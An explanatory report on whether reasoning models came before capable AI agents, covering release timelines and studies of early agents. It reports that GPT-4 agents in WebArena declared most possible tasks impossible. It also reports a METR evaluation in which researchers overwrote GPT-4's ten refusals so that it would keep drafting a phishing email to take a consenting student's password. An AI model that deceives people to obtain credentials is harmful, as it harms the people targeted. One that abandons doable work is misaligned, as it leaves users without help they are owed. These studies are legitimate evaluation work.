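# Whether reasoning models arrived before capable AI agents, 2023 to 2025

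## The claim that reasoning had to come before agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, with a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) choosing each step. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers. Programmers began building agents on ordinary language models in spring 2023, when projects such as AutoGPT set OpenAI's GPT-4 to pursue goals by itself, and most attempts failed. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. Over the next year or so, agents came into regular use, especially in programming. Many people in the field have concluded that reasoning had to come before agents could work well. Others blame the early failures on weaker models, clumsy tools or a lack of suitable training.

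OpenAI gave the first of these views its clearest form before it released o1. In July 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, the company showed its staff a five-level scale for tracking progress towards software that outperforms people. Level 1 was conversation, which ChatGPT already offered. Level 2, "Reasoners", meant systems that can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools. Level 3, "Agents", meant systems that can spend several days taking actions for a user. Level 4 was AI that comes up with innovations, and Level 5 was AI that does the work of a whole organisation.

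Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that reasoning would help bring about agents. Days after the o1 preview, he told a T-Mobile event that the best thing about level two was that "it enables level three relatively quickly", as Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* reported. The list of levels alone does not imply this, since a company can number its goals by difficulty or by the order in which it expects to announce them. Altman also compared o1 with GPT-2, OpenAI's fairly weak language model of 2019, so he presumably expected the agents to come from o1's successors.

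OpenAI's scale deserves less credit as a forecast than later events might suggest. At the meeting where OpenAI's leaders presented it, they also demonstrated a GPT-4 research project that they thought showed human-like reasoning. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, said in Latent Space's June 2025 podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that he became convinced the method would work in October or November 2023. The company therefore knew that it was about to have reasoning models, rather than agents, when it presented the scale. Outsiders doubted that the steps had to come in order. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, thought OpenAI might well skip a level or two, and pointed to a rival scale from Google DeepMind that runs from "emerging" to "superhuman". DeepMind's scale grades how well a system performs and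 doesn't put any kind of ability before another. Everyday experience also gives reason for doubt, since plenty of people can run errands competently for days without being able to solve problems at doctoral level.

### Agents, scaffolds and chains of thought

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation piece by piece. It cannot open a file or visit a website by itself. The software around it, which developers call a scaffold or harness, lists the available tools in the model's input, carries out the requests the model writes, and adds the results to its next input. An agent is a model and scaffold running together in a loop until the model determines that the task is done.

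Suppose a shopkeeper's program calculates the average sale for each day, then averages those figures over the week, but crashes every Sunday. The shopkeeper asks an agent to fix it. The scaffold sends the model this request and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running programs. The model requests to run the program, and the scaffold runs it and returns a division-by-zero error. The model then requests the file, which shows that the program divides each day's takings by the number of sales. That number is zero on Sundays, when the shop is closed. The model requests an edit that sets Sunday's average to zero, then runs the program again. It no longer crashes, but the weekly average is too low because Sunday's zero counts as one of the seven days. A good agent detects this, undoes the edit and leaves closed days out of the weekly average. After a final run, the model sends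 a closing message without a tool request, and the scaffold ends the loop.

The model does not retain a goal between these steps. The goal is kept outside the model, and the loop has to feed it back in at every cycle, according to a 2026 article from the University of Sydney.

People have used the word "agent" for many other things. The programmer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions from Twitter users before settling on a short one, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from the AI company Anthropic, also distinguishes agents from workflows. A programmer fixes the sequence of steps in a workflow in advance, whereas the model directs the sequence in an agent. OpenAI's press material of October 2025, which Willison (2025) criticised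 as vague, described an agent as a system that can work independently on a user's behalf. That definition would include many workflows, which matters here because workflows require much less of the model.

Between reading the error message and making the edit, the model may write out a chain of thought, reasoning that Sunday has no sales, so either its figure must be zero or the day must be dropped. Ilge Akkaya of the o1 team compared this to the lines a person writes while solving an integral, in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded soon after o1's release. A prompt can get any model that follows instructions to produce a chain of thought, but the CS 288 lecture slides *LLM Reasoning and Agents* (2026) distinguish reasoning models as those explicitly trained to do so. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide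 for researchers, describes the training method as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems, an automatic check marks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Akkaya's colleague Hunter Lightman recalled reading an early version's chains of thought and finding places where the model got stuck, wrote that it had gone wrong and tried another approach. The team called this backtracking, and the model needs to do it in the shop program after the first edit.

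Reasoning and reasoning models are different things, and agents could do some reasoning well before o1. *Language Agents* (Yao, 2024), a Princeton dissertation from May 2024, defined a class of agents that use language models "to reason to act". The claim has to be about long, trained reasoning, because a broader meaning of "reasoning" would make it true by definition. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes reasoning as "the central mechanism of intelligent agents", but it counts planning, tool use and search as parts of reasoning. Nobody could build an agent without reasoning in that sense, so no experiment could disprove that version of the claim.

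### Order and dependence

Release dates can show whether reasoning models came before agents, but not whether agents depended on them, because both may have depended on something earlier, such as better underlying models. Brown told Latent Space that long thinking did almost nothing for small models, because the underlying model has to be good enough first. If he is right, better underlying models could have produced reasoning models and capable agents within a few months of each other, even if neither depended on the other.

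The claim that agents depended on reasoning models can also be stronger or weaker. The strongest version is that no agent could have been capable without one. A single model without reasoning training that handled long tasks reliably would refute it. Brown's remarks suggest a weaker version. GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training, plays tic-tac-toe decently but makes occasional mistakes, and he allowed that a still larger model might play perfectly without long thinking. Reasoning would then be necessary only to keep capable agents affordable. He also recalled that, before reasoning models, developers built elaborate systems that made many calls to GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, to get reasoning behaviour. Reasoning models then made these systems unnecessary and often harmful. His account is good testimony that trained reasoning was the better route, but it also implies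 that developers could already get reasoning behaviour without it.

The people who built reasoning models were cautious about whether they were sufficient, so that a simple loop around one would give a capable agent. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that o1 was already better than he was at mathematics but still worse at software engineering, a mismatch that gave him pause. Brown thought that o3, o1's successor, would get "not very far" in the video game Pokémon with no harness. *GSM-Agent* (2025) offers a way to measure such gaps. It compares models on the same or similar tasks in a static setting, where the prompt contains everything the model needs, and an agentic one, where the model must also decide what to read, when to verify and how to recover from a dead end. The wider the gap between a reasoning model's results in the two settings, the stronger the evidence that reasoning alone is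 not sufficient.

The most modest claim is that reasoning models *accelerated* agents that were improving anyway. Altman's "relatively quickly" and much of what users report fit this claim at least as well as the stronger ones. Willison (2025) wrote in his review of the year, *2025*, that "the real unlock of reasoning was in driving tools", because a reasoning model can plan several steps, carry them out and revise the plan based on the results. His example was web search. Attaching a search engine to a language model had previously given questionable results, but now it worked even for complicated questions. Willison tests these systems constantly, so his judgement is useful, but the models he used in 2025 differed from those of 2024 in more than their reasoning, and a user cannot tell which difference caused the improvement.

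### What counts as arrival

Whether reasoning models came before agents depends on what counts as the arrival of agents. If a first attempt is enough, agents arrived in spring 2023, well over a year before reasoning models. Counting from the first product gives much the same result. The first coding agent Willison encountered, by his account, was ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, which in early 2023 could already write Python code and run it in a sealed-off environment. A stricter definition might require a product built around the agent, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which appeared in February 2025, after the reasoning model o1. By December, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of a billion dollars a year.

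Reliable performance is harder to date, and people who followed the same products disagreed about it. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that the year had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". The computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in January 2026 that this had not happened outside programming (*Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*). He cited a run in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. In remarks that Willison reproduced in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said coding agents were good at routine code but had been "net unhelpful" on a project of his own. Willison concluded that an assistant that does anything one asks had not appeared in 2025, but that agents for coding and search had become extraordinarily useful.

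Whichever of these dates is used, reliable agents came after o1. Whether agents depended on reasoning models is worth arguing about only for reliable agents, because people had already attempted agents without reasoning models, as with AutoGPT. But reliability is a matter of degree and varies by task, so a fair test has to compare models on the same task.

### Other reasons the early agents may have failed

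In a May 2025 interview with the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalled Douglas's explanation from a year earlier that agents lacked "the extra nines of reliability", the step from 99 per cent to 99.9 and beyond. Unreliability is a symptom that several faults could produce. If the fault was missing reasoning, it should show in the agent's decisions. The agent in the shop would set Sunday to zero, see the wrong weekly figure, and either stop or try the same edit again. Letting the same model write a longer chain of thought, with the same tools and scaffold, should then fix the problem. The rival explanations predict other patterns.

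One possible explanation is that the underlying models of 2023 were weaker. A model that does not connect "division by zero" with an empty list of sales will not repair the program, however long it deliberates. Later models with better general training but no reasoning training could test this explanation. If their performance in the same loop improved steadily, much of the improvement came from better base models, but not if performance stayed flat until reasoning training was introduced.

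Limited context length could cause failures that look like bad judgement. A model can take in only so much text at once, its context, and the record of an agent's run grows with every step. As Willison points out, that record also serves as the agent's short-term memory. Once the record exceeds the limit, the scaffold has to cut or condense something. If it drops the shopkeeper's remark about what the weekly figure ought to be, the model can't tell that the repair went wrong. Failures with this cause should occur mostly late in long runs and disappear when the same model has a longer context, whereas poor reasoning would cause failures in short tasks too.

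A well-documented case supports the view that clumsy tools held agents back. While building an agent to fix real software faults, Anthropic's engineers found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths (locations given from the current folder) once the agent had moved out of the main folder. They changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the model then used it without error and with no extra reasoning. The team reports spending more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. This is the clearest kind of evidence available for the effect of tools, because only the interface changes, but this fix explains only one class of mistakes. The team's guide to building agents also lists several abilities that had matured by late 2024, including understanding complex inputs, reasoning and planning, reliable tool use and recovery from errors, without singling out reasoning.

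Cost could keep even a working agent off the market, because every step means another call to the model, usually with the whole record of the task attached. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan whether he would change his mind if an agent could reliably plan a wedding by triple-checking everything, but was too slow and expensive to sell. He said he would, but that he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable. Such an agent, built on an ordinary model before o1, would be strong evidence that cost had held agents back.

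The last rival explanation is that early models had not been trained to act. They had learned to continue text and answer questions, and such a model may describe the repair to the shopkeeper without making it, or declare success without running the program. The remedy would be practice on whole tasks with real tools. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent team gave the model a virtual computer with browsers and a command line, and trained it with reinforcement learning. Evidence for this explanation over missing reasoning would be an ordinary model that becomes a good agent through such practice while writing little or no chain of thought, or a strong reasoning model that remains a poor agent until it gets the practice. The two explanations are hard to separate in commercial models because the same reinforcement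 learning run can teach a model both to write long chains of thought and to use tools.

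## What was released when, from AutoGPT to ChatGPT agent

Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method for building agents, in October 2022, almost two years before the first reasoning model came out. ReAct prompts an ordinary language model to alternate short written thoughts with actions, such as searching Wikipedia. AutoGPT and a similar free program, BabyAGI, followed in spring 2023.

Those programs had to explain in the prompt how the model should request a tool, with no guarantee that it would keep to the format. OpenAI removed much of that difficulty on 13 June 2023, when it released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned to recognise when a question needed a tool and to write the request in a fixed format (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). A developer could describe a weather service, for example, and the model would reply with the service's name and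 the city to look up. Willison called this effectively an implementation of ReAct. Ordinary models therefore had native tool calling, the trained ability to request tools, fifteen months before the o1 preview. OpenAI also cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's input price by a quarter and added a version with four times the usual context, about twenty pages of text. Any of these three changes could explain why a developer's agent got further that summer.

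The main agents came out in this order:

| Date | Agent | Model behind it | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | ReAct (a research method) | Google's PaLM | No |
| Spring 2023 | AutoGPT and BabyAGI | GPT-4 and other OpenAI models | No |
| March 2024 | Devin | Not disclosed at launch | No reasoning model was on sale yet |
| 22 October 2024 | Computer use (a feature for developers) | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No |
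| 23 January 2025 | Operator | Computer-Using Agent | Yes, though outside OpenAI's o-series |
| 2 February 2025 | Deep research | A version of o3 | Yes |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code (preview) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes, with an optional thinking mode |
| March 2025 | Manus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and adapted Qwen models | No, for its main model |
| May 2025 | Codex | codex-1, a version of o3 | Yes |
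| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | A new model without a public name | Yes |

Devin was a software engineering agent from the start-up Cognition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not in the table because it is a model rather than an agent, but it was very important to agent developers. Anthropic first released it in June 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases improved Claude models that can control your computer* (2024), and upgraded it four months later. Neither version had a thinking mode, a setting that lets a model write a long chain of thought before it answers. By October, the software company Replit was using the model to develop part of its product, Replit Agent.

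Operator, which carries out tasks on websites through its own browser, is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. Given a screenshot, the model writes a chain of thought about what to do next, then clicks, scrolls or types. This fits the definition of a reasoning model fairly well, although the chain of thought before a single click may be much shorter than o1's on a mathematics problem.

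The other OpenAI products are easier to classify. Deep research, which searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report, ran on a version of o3 adapted for browsing and data analysis. Codex, a programming agent that works on OpenAI's servers, ran on another version of o3. OpenAI had used the name a month earlier for Codex CLI, an open-source agent for a programmer's own machine, which it released alongside o3 and o4-mini (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*). ChatGPT agent then took over the work of Operator and gave deep research a visual browser. Both of these predecessors already ran on models trained to reason.

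Manus, a general-purpose agent from a start-up of the same name, went against this trend. Its co-founder Yichao Ji said at launch that it used Claude and fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. When the team began, the best Claude model available to them was the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did no long reasoning, so they added auxiliary models to compensate. By March 2025, several reasoning models were on sale, and the team was testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

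### Reasoning models without tools

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 without function calling, which GPT-4 had offered since June 2023 (OpenAI, 2024). The model also could not browse the web or accept files in ChatGPT, and OpenAI said GPT-4o would be more capable for many common uses in the near term. Developers could still describe tools in the prompt, as AutoGPT's developers had done, but only those in OpenAI's highest usage tier had access, and they were limited to twenty requests a minute.

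Tool access then arrived piecemeal:

| Date | Reasoning model | Tools at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | No function calling for developers, no browsing in ChatGPT |
| December 2024 | o1 | Function calling for developers, still no browsing in ChatGPT |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | OpenAI announced results but did not release the model |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | No function calling for developers |
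| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes, but long thinking came before the response and not between tool requests |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Every tool in ChatGPT, including in the middle of a chain of thought |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Yes, with thinking between tool requests (in beta) |

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini seven months after the o1 preview and presented them as its first reasoning models able to combine every tool within ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). In February, deep research had already let a version of o3 browse the web and run Python code, but not use the full set of tools. The new models could also use tools partway through their reasoning. The o3 and o4-mini system card gives the examples of searching the web, cropping an image and analysing data in Python (OpenAI, 2025).

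Anthropic's models went through a similar change. At launch, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did its extended thinking, Anthropic's name for a long chain of thought, before it began its response. But an agent needs to think again each time a result comes back, so Anthropic suggested that developers add a "think" tool, which only gives the model a place to write down its reasoning between actions. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, made the tool largely unnecessary because they could alternate between extended thinking and using tools.

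This changes which date to use for the arrival of reasoning models. If agents depended on reasoning models, they presumably needed ones that could use tools, and the public had little access to those before 2025. Connecting reasoning to tools may therefore explain part of the delay between the o1 preview and the agents of 2025. But Operator, deep research and the preview of Claude Code all came out before o3 with its full set of tools, so using o3's release as the date would put these agents before reasoning models.

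### First attempt, first product, first dependable product

By first attempt, agents win easily, since AutoGPT preceded the o1 preview by about seventeen months and ReAct by twenty-three.

Agents also came first by date of first product, though less clearly. Even if Code Interpreter is excluded as a feature added to ChatGPT, Cognition announced Devin in March 2024, six months before the o1 preview. But it gave only a limited number of customers access until it opened general sales in December, three months after the preview. Without Code Interpreter, the order therefore depends on whether a product is dated from its announcement or from when anyone could buy it.

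Release dates do not show whether agents were dependable, so the best evidence is how developers described their own products and what their trials found. Computer use lets Claude operate an ordinary desktop through screenshots and mouse movements. Anthropic called it experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes two mishaps during the filming of launch demonstrations. In one, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In the other, it broke off from a programming task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

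Three months later, OpenAI published results for a handful of tasks that Operator's model had attempted ten times each. It succeeded every time at creating a shopping list in the to-do program Todoist, but only three times at finding a Seattle townhouse that met several conditions on a property website. It succeeded eight times at hiring a London concert hall when given exact hours and a hint to look in the website's filters, but only three times without them. A person who already knows which filters to use gains little by delegating the search, so OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) was right to call the product a research preview. Operator was also available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

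Claude Code has the best claim to be the first dependable agent in the table. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* reports that in early tests it finished tasks in one pass that would normally take more than 45 minutes of manual work. Anthropic made it generally available on 22 May 2025 (*Introducing Claude 4*, 2025), eight months after the o1 preview. General availability doesn't prove reliability, but programmers then paid for the product in large numbers. In this sense, reasoning models came first, at least for programming. For errands on the web, none of these releases clearly counts as dependable, including the last of them, ChatGPT agent, which got stuck on Newport's drop-down menu.

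### OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite routes

OpenAI released a reasoning model in September 2024 and its first agent for the general public four months later, following the order in its five-level scale. This does not show that reasoning must come first, because a company that believes it must will work on reasoning first and release agents later, whether or not the belief is true.

Anthropic, by contrast, released computer use in October 2024 on a model with no thinking mode, and did not offer a thinking mode until Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) also reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1-preview, the first reasoning model, at fixing real software issues. The upgraded model, released forty days after o1-preview, was therefore the better one for a programming agent, even though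 it had no thinking mode.

Anthropic's October release of computer use counts against the idea that every company had to reach "Level 2" before it could start on "Level 3". Anthropic saw the model correct itself and try again when it met an obstacle, which is close to the backtracking that Lightman's team at OpenAI had noticed in o1. But Anthropic gave no figures for how often this happened, and computer use was far from a finished agent. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, pointed out that developers had to provide the computer themselves, whereas OpenAI ran one for users of Code Interpreter. The release is therefore consistent with the narrower claim that *reliable* agents need trained reasoning.

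Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a harder case for both sides, because Anthropic released its first thinking mode and its first programming agent, Claude Code, on the same day. Even so, the agent does not seem to have depended on the thinking mode. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code list the ability to ask for thinking, by typing "think" or "ultrathink", as an addition in version 0.2.44. The notes put that version under 2 April 2025, but they put more than a dozen others under the same date, so the feature was probably somewhat older. It still came after the first versions, so the earliest users seem to have had a model capable of extended thinking but no built-in way to turn it on. Anthropic was already calling the tool indispensable to its own engineers at launch.

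The early Claude Code doesn't show what an agent could do on a model without reasoning training. Thinking mode is a setting on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) stresses that turning it on does not switch to a different model. With thinking off, the model has still been through whatever training taught it to reason, and it may keep some of the benefit. The early Claude Code does make it less likely that the agent needed a long chain of thought at every step.

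Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from the model before it in more than its thinking mode. Anthropic credited the new model's better results as an agent to both extended thinking and training as an agent. It also said that it had put somewhat less weight on competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and more on the kinds of work businesses actually do. Claude Code also changed quickly between February and May. Besides thinking, the release notes list automatic condensing of long conversations, a to-do list to keep the model on track (30 April) and web search (8 May). On 22 May, Anthropic moved Claude Code out of preview and introduced two new models and thinking between tool requests. It reported the new models' main programming results with extended thinking off. If Claude Code became dependable that spring, the release dates don't show which of these changes was responsible.

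### What lay behind the release dates

Companies use their models before releasing them, so public release dates are an imprecise guide to which came first. OpenAI released deep research about ten weeks before o3, the model it was based on. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes its engine as an early version of o3, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had likewise described the o1 preview as an early version of a model that still needed work. OpenAI's staff could therefore experiment with agents built on reasoning models before outsiders had either. The public got reasoning models in September 2024, but that date is weak evidence of when agent developers inside OpenAI could start using them.

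Business decisions also affected release dates. Anthropic released computer use early to get feedback from developers. If it had waited until the feature was reliable, its thinking mode would have come first, and its record would look much more like OpenAI's. OpenAI limited deep research to Pro subscribers at first because each query took so much computing power, then extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 February. Dating products from their general availability makes those that need more computing power look later than those that need less, even if both worked equally well on the first day.

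There is some evidence that reasoning models helped lead to deep research rather than just preceding it. In a talk for the OpenAI Forum, the team said reasoning models had inspired them to start the project. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) lists Brown, Akkaya and Lightman, who had all worked on o1, as contributors, and the team trained the agent with the same reinforcement learning methods as o1. It also lists Shunyu Yao, who had led the work on ReAct and is credited as a contributor to Operator. These products therefore combined work on prompting ordinary models to act with work on training models to reason.

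That is good evidence that deep research, as OpenAI built it, depended on reasoning models. It does not apply to Devin or Manus, whose makers started from ordinary models. It also does not show how well GPT-4o would have done if the same team had given it a browser and Python and trained it just as hard to find information, without teaching it to think at length.

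## How the agents of 2023 worked and what went wrong in their runs

Toran Bruce Richards, a software developer in Edinburgh, put AutoGPT online on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. BabyAGI followed within days. People were soon using AutoGPT to research new products and prepare for podcasts, Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*

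### AutoGPT's loop

The user typed in a goal, and AutoGPT then prompted GPT-4 over and over without further help. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, connected the program to WebShop, an imitation shopping site with over a million products copied from Amazon, and printed some of GPT-4's replies. One goal was to buy a folding storage box in faux leather, measuring 60 by 40 by 40 centimetres, for less than $160. One turn of the loop went like this:

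1. The scaffold wrote a prompt containing the goal, the available commands, the latest result (here a page of ten search results) and any earlier steps it had retrieved from memory.
2. GPT-4 wrote its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of its own idea, each under a separate label. It picked one of the ten listings, wrote that the size, material and price all matched, and planned to open the listing, review the details and buy. Under "criticism" it wrote "N/A".
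3. In the same reply, GPT-4 wrote a command in JSON, a notation that programs can read. The command's name was "click", and the item's code came after it.
4. The scaffold picked out the command and carried it out.
5. The scaffold stored the step in memory, and the loop began again with the new page.

Yang and colleagues also tried an open model called Vicuna, which could not produce properly formatted replies and so never bought anything.

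LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, compared AutoGPT with earlier agents in *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations* and identified the memory in step 5 as the main difference. A ReAct-style agent passed the full list of past steps to the model each time. AutoGPT's runs were too long for that, so its scaffold searched the stored steps and passed on only those closest in meaning to the current situation. This kept the prompt short, but it could leave out an important fact that came from a step about something else.

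GPT-4's reasoning about the storage box was doubtful. It wrote that the size of the listing it chose matched, although the title gave a size beginning "40x40". The listing may have offered other sizes, but GPT-4 had not yet opened it. Another listing on the same page was for a faux leather storage bench of exactly the right size at $100, although its title did not mention folding. GPT-4 also got bad advice from a smaller model that Yang and colleagues had added, which suggested the same item GPT-4 chose.

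AutoGPT had GPT-4 write a chain of thought before every action and gave it a set place to catch its own mistakes. But the reasoning was only a few lines long, and GPT-4 had not been trained with reinforcement learning to use those lines well.

### BabyAGI's task list

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI while trying to automate the work of a start-up founder. Unlike AutoGPT, which chose one action at a time, BabyAGI had the model write a full list of tasks, do the first, and then revise the list based on the result. For the shopkeeper's faulty program, the tasks might be to run the program, read the file, fix the average and check the weekly figure. When the program returned an error message, the model would rewrite the remaining tasks.

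LangChain's developers thought the list helped because it tracked the agent's progress, as they had noticed that ordinary agents sometimes forgot their original objective after a few steps. BabyAGI's model also reasoned in text before acting, by writing and revising a plan rather than noting its thoughts before each command. But Nakajima's first version did not carry out its tasks in the outside world, as Kahn pointed out. Other developers, including LangChain's, added that ability later. Many early demonstrations of BabyAGI are therefore better evidence of GPT-4's planning than of its ability to act.

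### One failed run, step by step

The best published record of a failing agent from this period comes from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a paper by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each agent could write down its reasoning and run commands. Three could also browse the web and delegate work to subagents, which were copies of the model that began with an empty context.

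In one test, a GPT-4 agent had to obtain a student's Harvard password with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted any email. The agent took more than a hundred actions, and its errors entered in this order:

- **A lost fact.** The agent delegated the research on the student but left out that the student was at Harvard. The subagent looked up someone else with the same name, and the agent then wrote its email around that person's work.
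- **A wrong step.** The agent needed an imitation of the university's login page. It wrote one from its own summary of the original, and the result was completely unconvincing.
- **Another lost fact.** The researchers had left details of an email account on the server. The agent ignored them and tried to sign up for web hosting with an invented address.
- **A repeated action.** A security check stopped the agent at the first hosting company. On the second company's site it clicked the wrong element again and again, and the run ended there.

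The agent could not have done even this much alone. Ten times, GPT-4 refused to continue and a researcher replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task". A researcher also stepped in once when the browsing tool failed.

None of the serious errors in this run was a malformed command, the remaining kind of fault, but GPT-4 made such mistakes too. In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked it to change a sports team's capacity in a database and told it to reply with the word "Action" and a database command. GPT-4 instead gave a general explanation of such commands, showed a template with blanks, and ended with "Let's execute this operation." It was plainly capable of the task, but its reply gave the scaffold nothing to run, and the test allowed no second try.

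### How often GPT-4 succeeded

The four agents in the METR tests attempted the same twelve tasks and succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs. All four found a password in a set of files. Only one could list the ten most-read articles on the BBC's news site, and none could count the dogs in a photograph. Larger studies in 2023 used more tasks, and one of them also tested people.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of four kinds of website, including a shop and a discussion forum, and wrote 812 tasks for them. The three studies with the most comparable success rates gave these results:

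| Study and tasks | GPT-4 agent | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: 50 purchases in WebShop | 24% | 22.7% for small models trained on the shop |
| Yang and colleagues: 134 household tasks in a text game | 48.5% | 30.6% for a small model trained on the game |
| Liu and colleagues: 50 household tasks in the same game | 78% | 16% for GPT-3.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues: 812 tasks on websites | 14.4% | 78.2% for people, on a sample of 170 tasks |

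GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that Grégoire Mialon and colleagues released in November 2023, showed a similar gap. People answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins 15 per cent. The questions are simple for people but require web browsing, reading files and reasoning together, so a low score does not show which of these the system lacked. Agents have since closed much of the gap. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) puts the best reported accuracy at between 64.8 and 93 per cent.

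The two household results are useful because both come from ALFWorld, a game in which an agent has to find objects, clean or heat them, and put them somewhere. GPT-4 succeeded 78 per cent of the time in one study and 48.5 per cent in the other. The studies used different samples of tasks, different prompts and perhaps different versions of GPT-4, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, almost 30 percentage points is a large difference between two agents built on GPT-4, which had no reasoning training.

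The 14.4 per cent scored on WebArena in 2023 was well below what GPT-4 could do with better software around it. *WebOperator* (2025) lists a 2024 agent that used a GPT-4 model and scored 35.5 per cent on the same tasks. People still did more than twice as well as that agent.

### What the researchers blamed

Yang and colleagues were the most optimistic. They concluded that AutoGPT had practical potential because, with GPT-4, it beat small models trained for each task. But it was sensitive to how they described the commands, performing poorly with instructions alone and much better with one to three examples. They suspected that GPT-3.5 and Claude did badly at the household tasks because neither model had seen a whole task carried out. *AutoGen* (2023) attributes AutoGPT's trouble with complicated rules to the program's limited extensibility, though AutoGen's developers had an obvious interest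 in that diagnosis because they were presenting a competing framework for building agents.

Liu and colleagues tested 27 models in eight environments and named poor long-term reasoning, decision-making and instruction following as the main obstacles. Incomplete runs most often ended because the agent reached the limit on turns or began repeating itself. This happened in 82.5 per cent of runs on lateral-thinking puzzles and 67.9 per cent of runs on questions about a large store of facts. They read this as a sign of weak reasoning, but an agent can also run out of turns because it works slowly or cannot see what it has already tried, so their evidence for the first two obstacles is weaker than it looks.

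The scaffold in these tests could make the model lose important facts. It cut the conversation to about 3,500 tokens (short words or pieces of words) and gave the model only a count of the missing messages. Runs in which this happened did not count as context failures. That category covered only runs that overflowed the model's limit, which happened with just two older models. The figures also pool all 27 models, most of them far weaker than GPT-4.

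Other failures in the same study seem to have had causes other than poor reasoning. In the database tasks, 53.3 per cent of runs ended because the reply had the wrong format, and in the household tasks, 64.1 per cent ended because the model chose an action that the game did not allow. Liu and colleagues suspected that models were falling back on patterns from their training, as GPT-4 seems to have done when it wrote its database lesson.

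In WebArena, the most common fault was giving up on possible tasks. Zhou and colleagues had included some impossible tasks and told the model to stop if it believed a task could not be done. GPT-4 then declared 54.9 per cent of the possible tasks impossible. Removing that instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.7 to 14.4 per cent. The prompt was only partly to blame, because GPT-4 still completed just 13 per cent of the possible tasks without the instruction. It was also inconsistent, completing every task in only four of 61 groups whose tasks differed only in details such as a name.

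Zhou and colleagues thought the models lacked active exploration and the ability to recover from failure. They attributed this to training on dialogues, which had taught GPT models to respond to whatever was immediately in front of them. Small differences in wording seldom matter in conversation, so a model may learn to overlook them, even though such a difference can be the only sign that a click on a web page has worked. On this explanation, the failures came from training rather than a lack of reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it.

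Kinniment and colleagues listed faults including repetitive loops, invented results, unrealistic plans and misdiagnosed errors. For one of their four agents, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a loop. They did not expect larger models to fix this predictably, but thought that further training or a better scaffold might. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an earlier version. This supports their view on training, but the earlier version also had a much shorter context, which could explain some of the difference.

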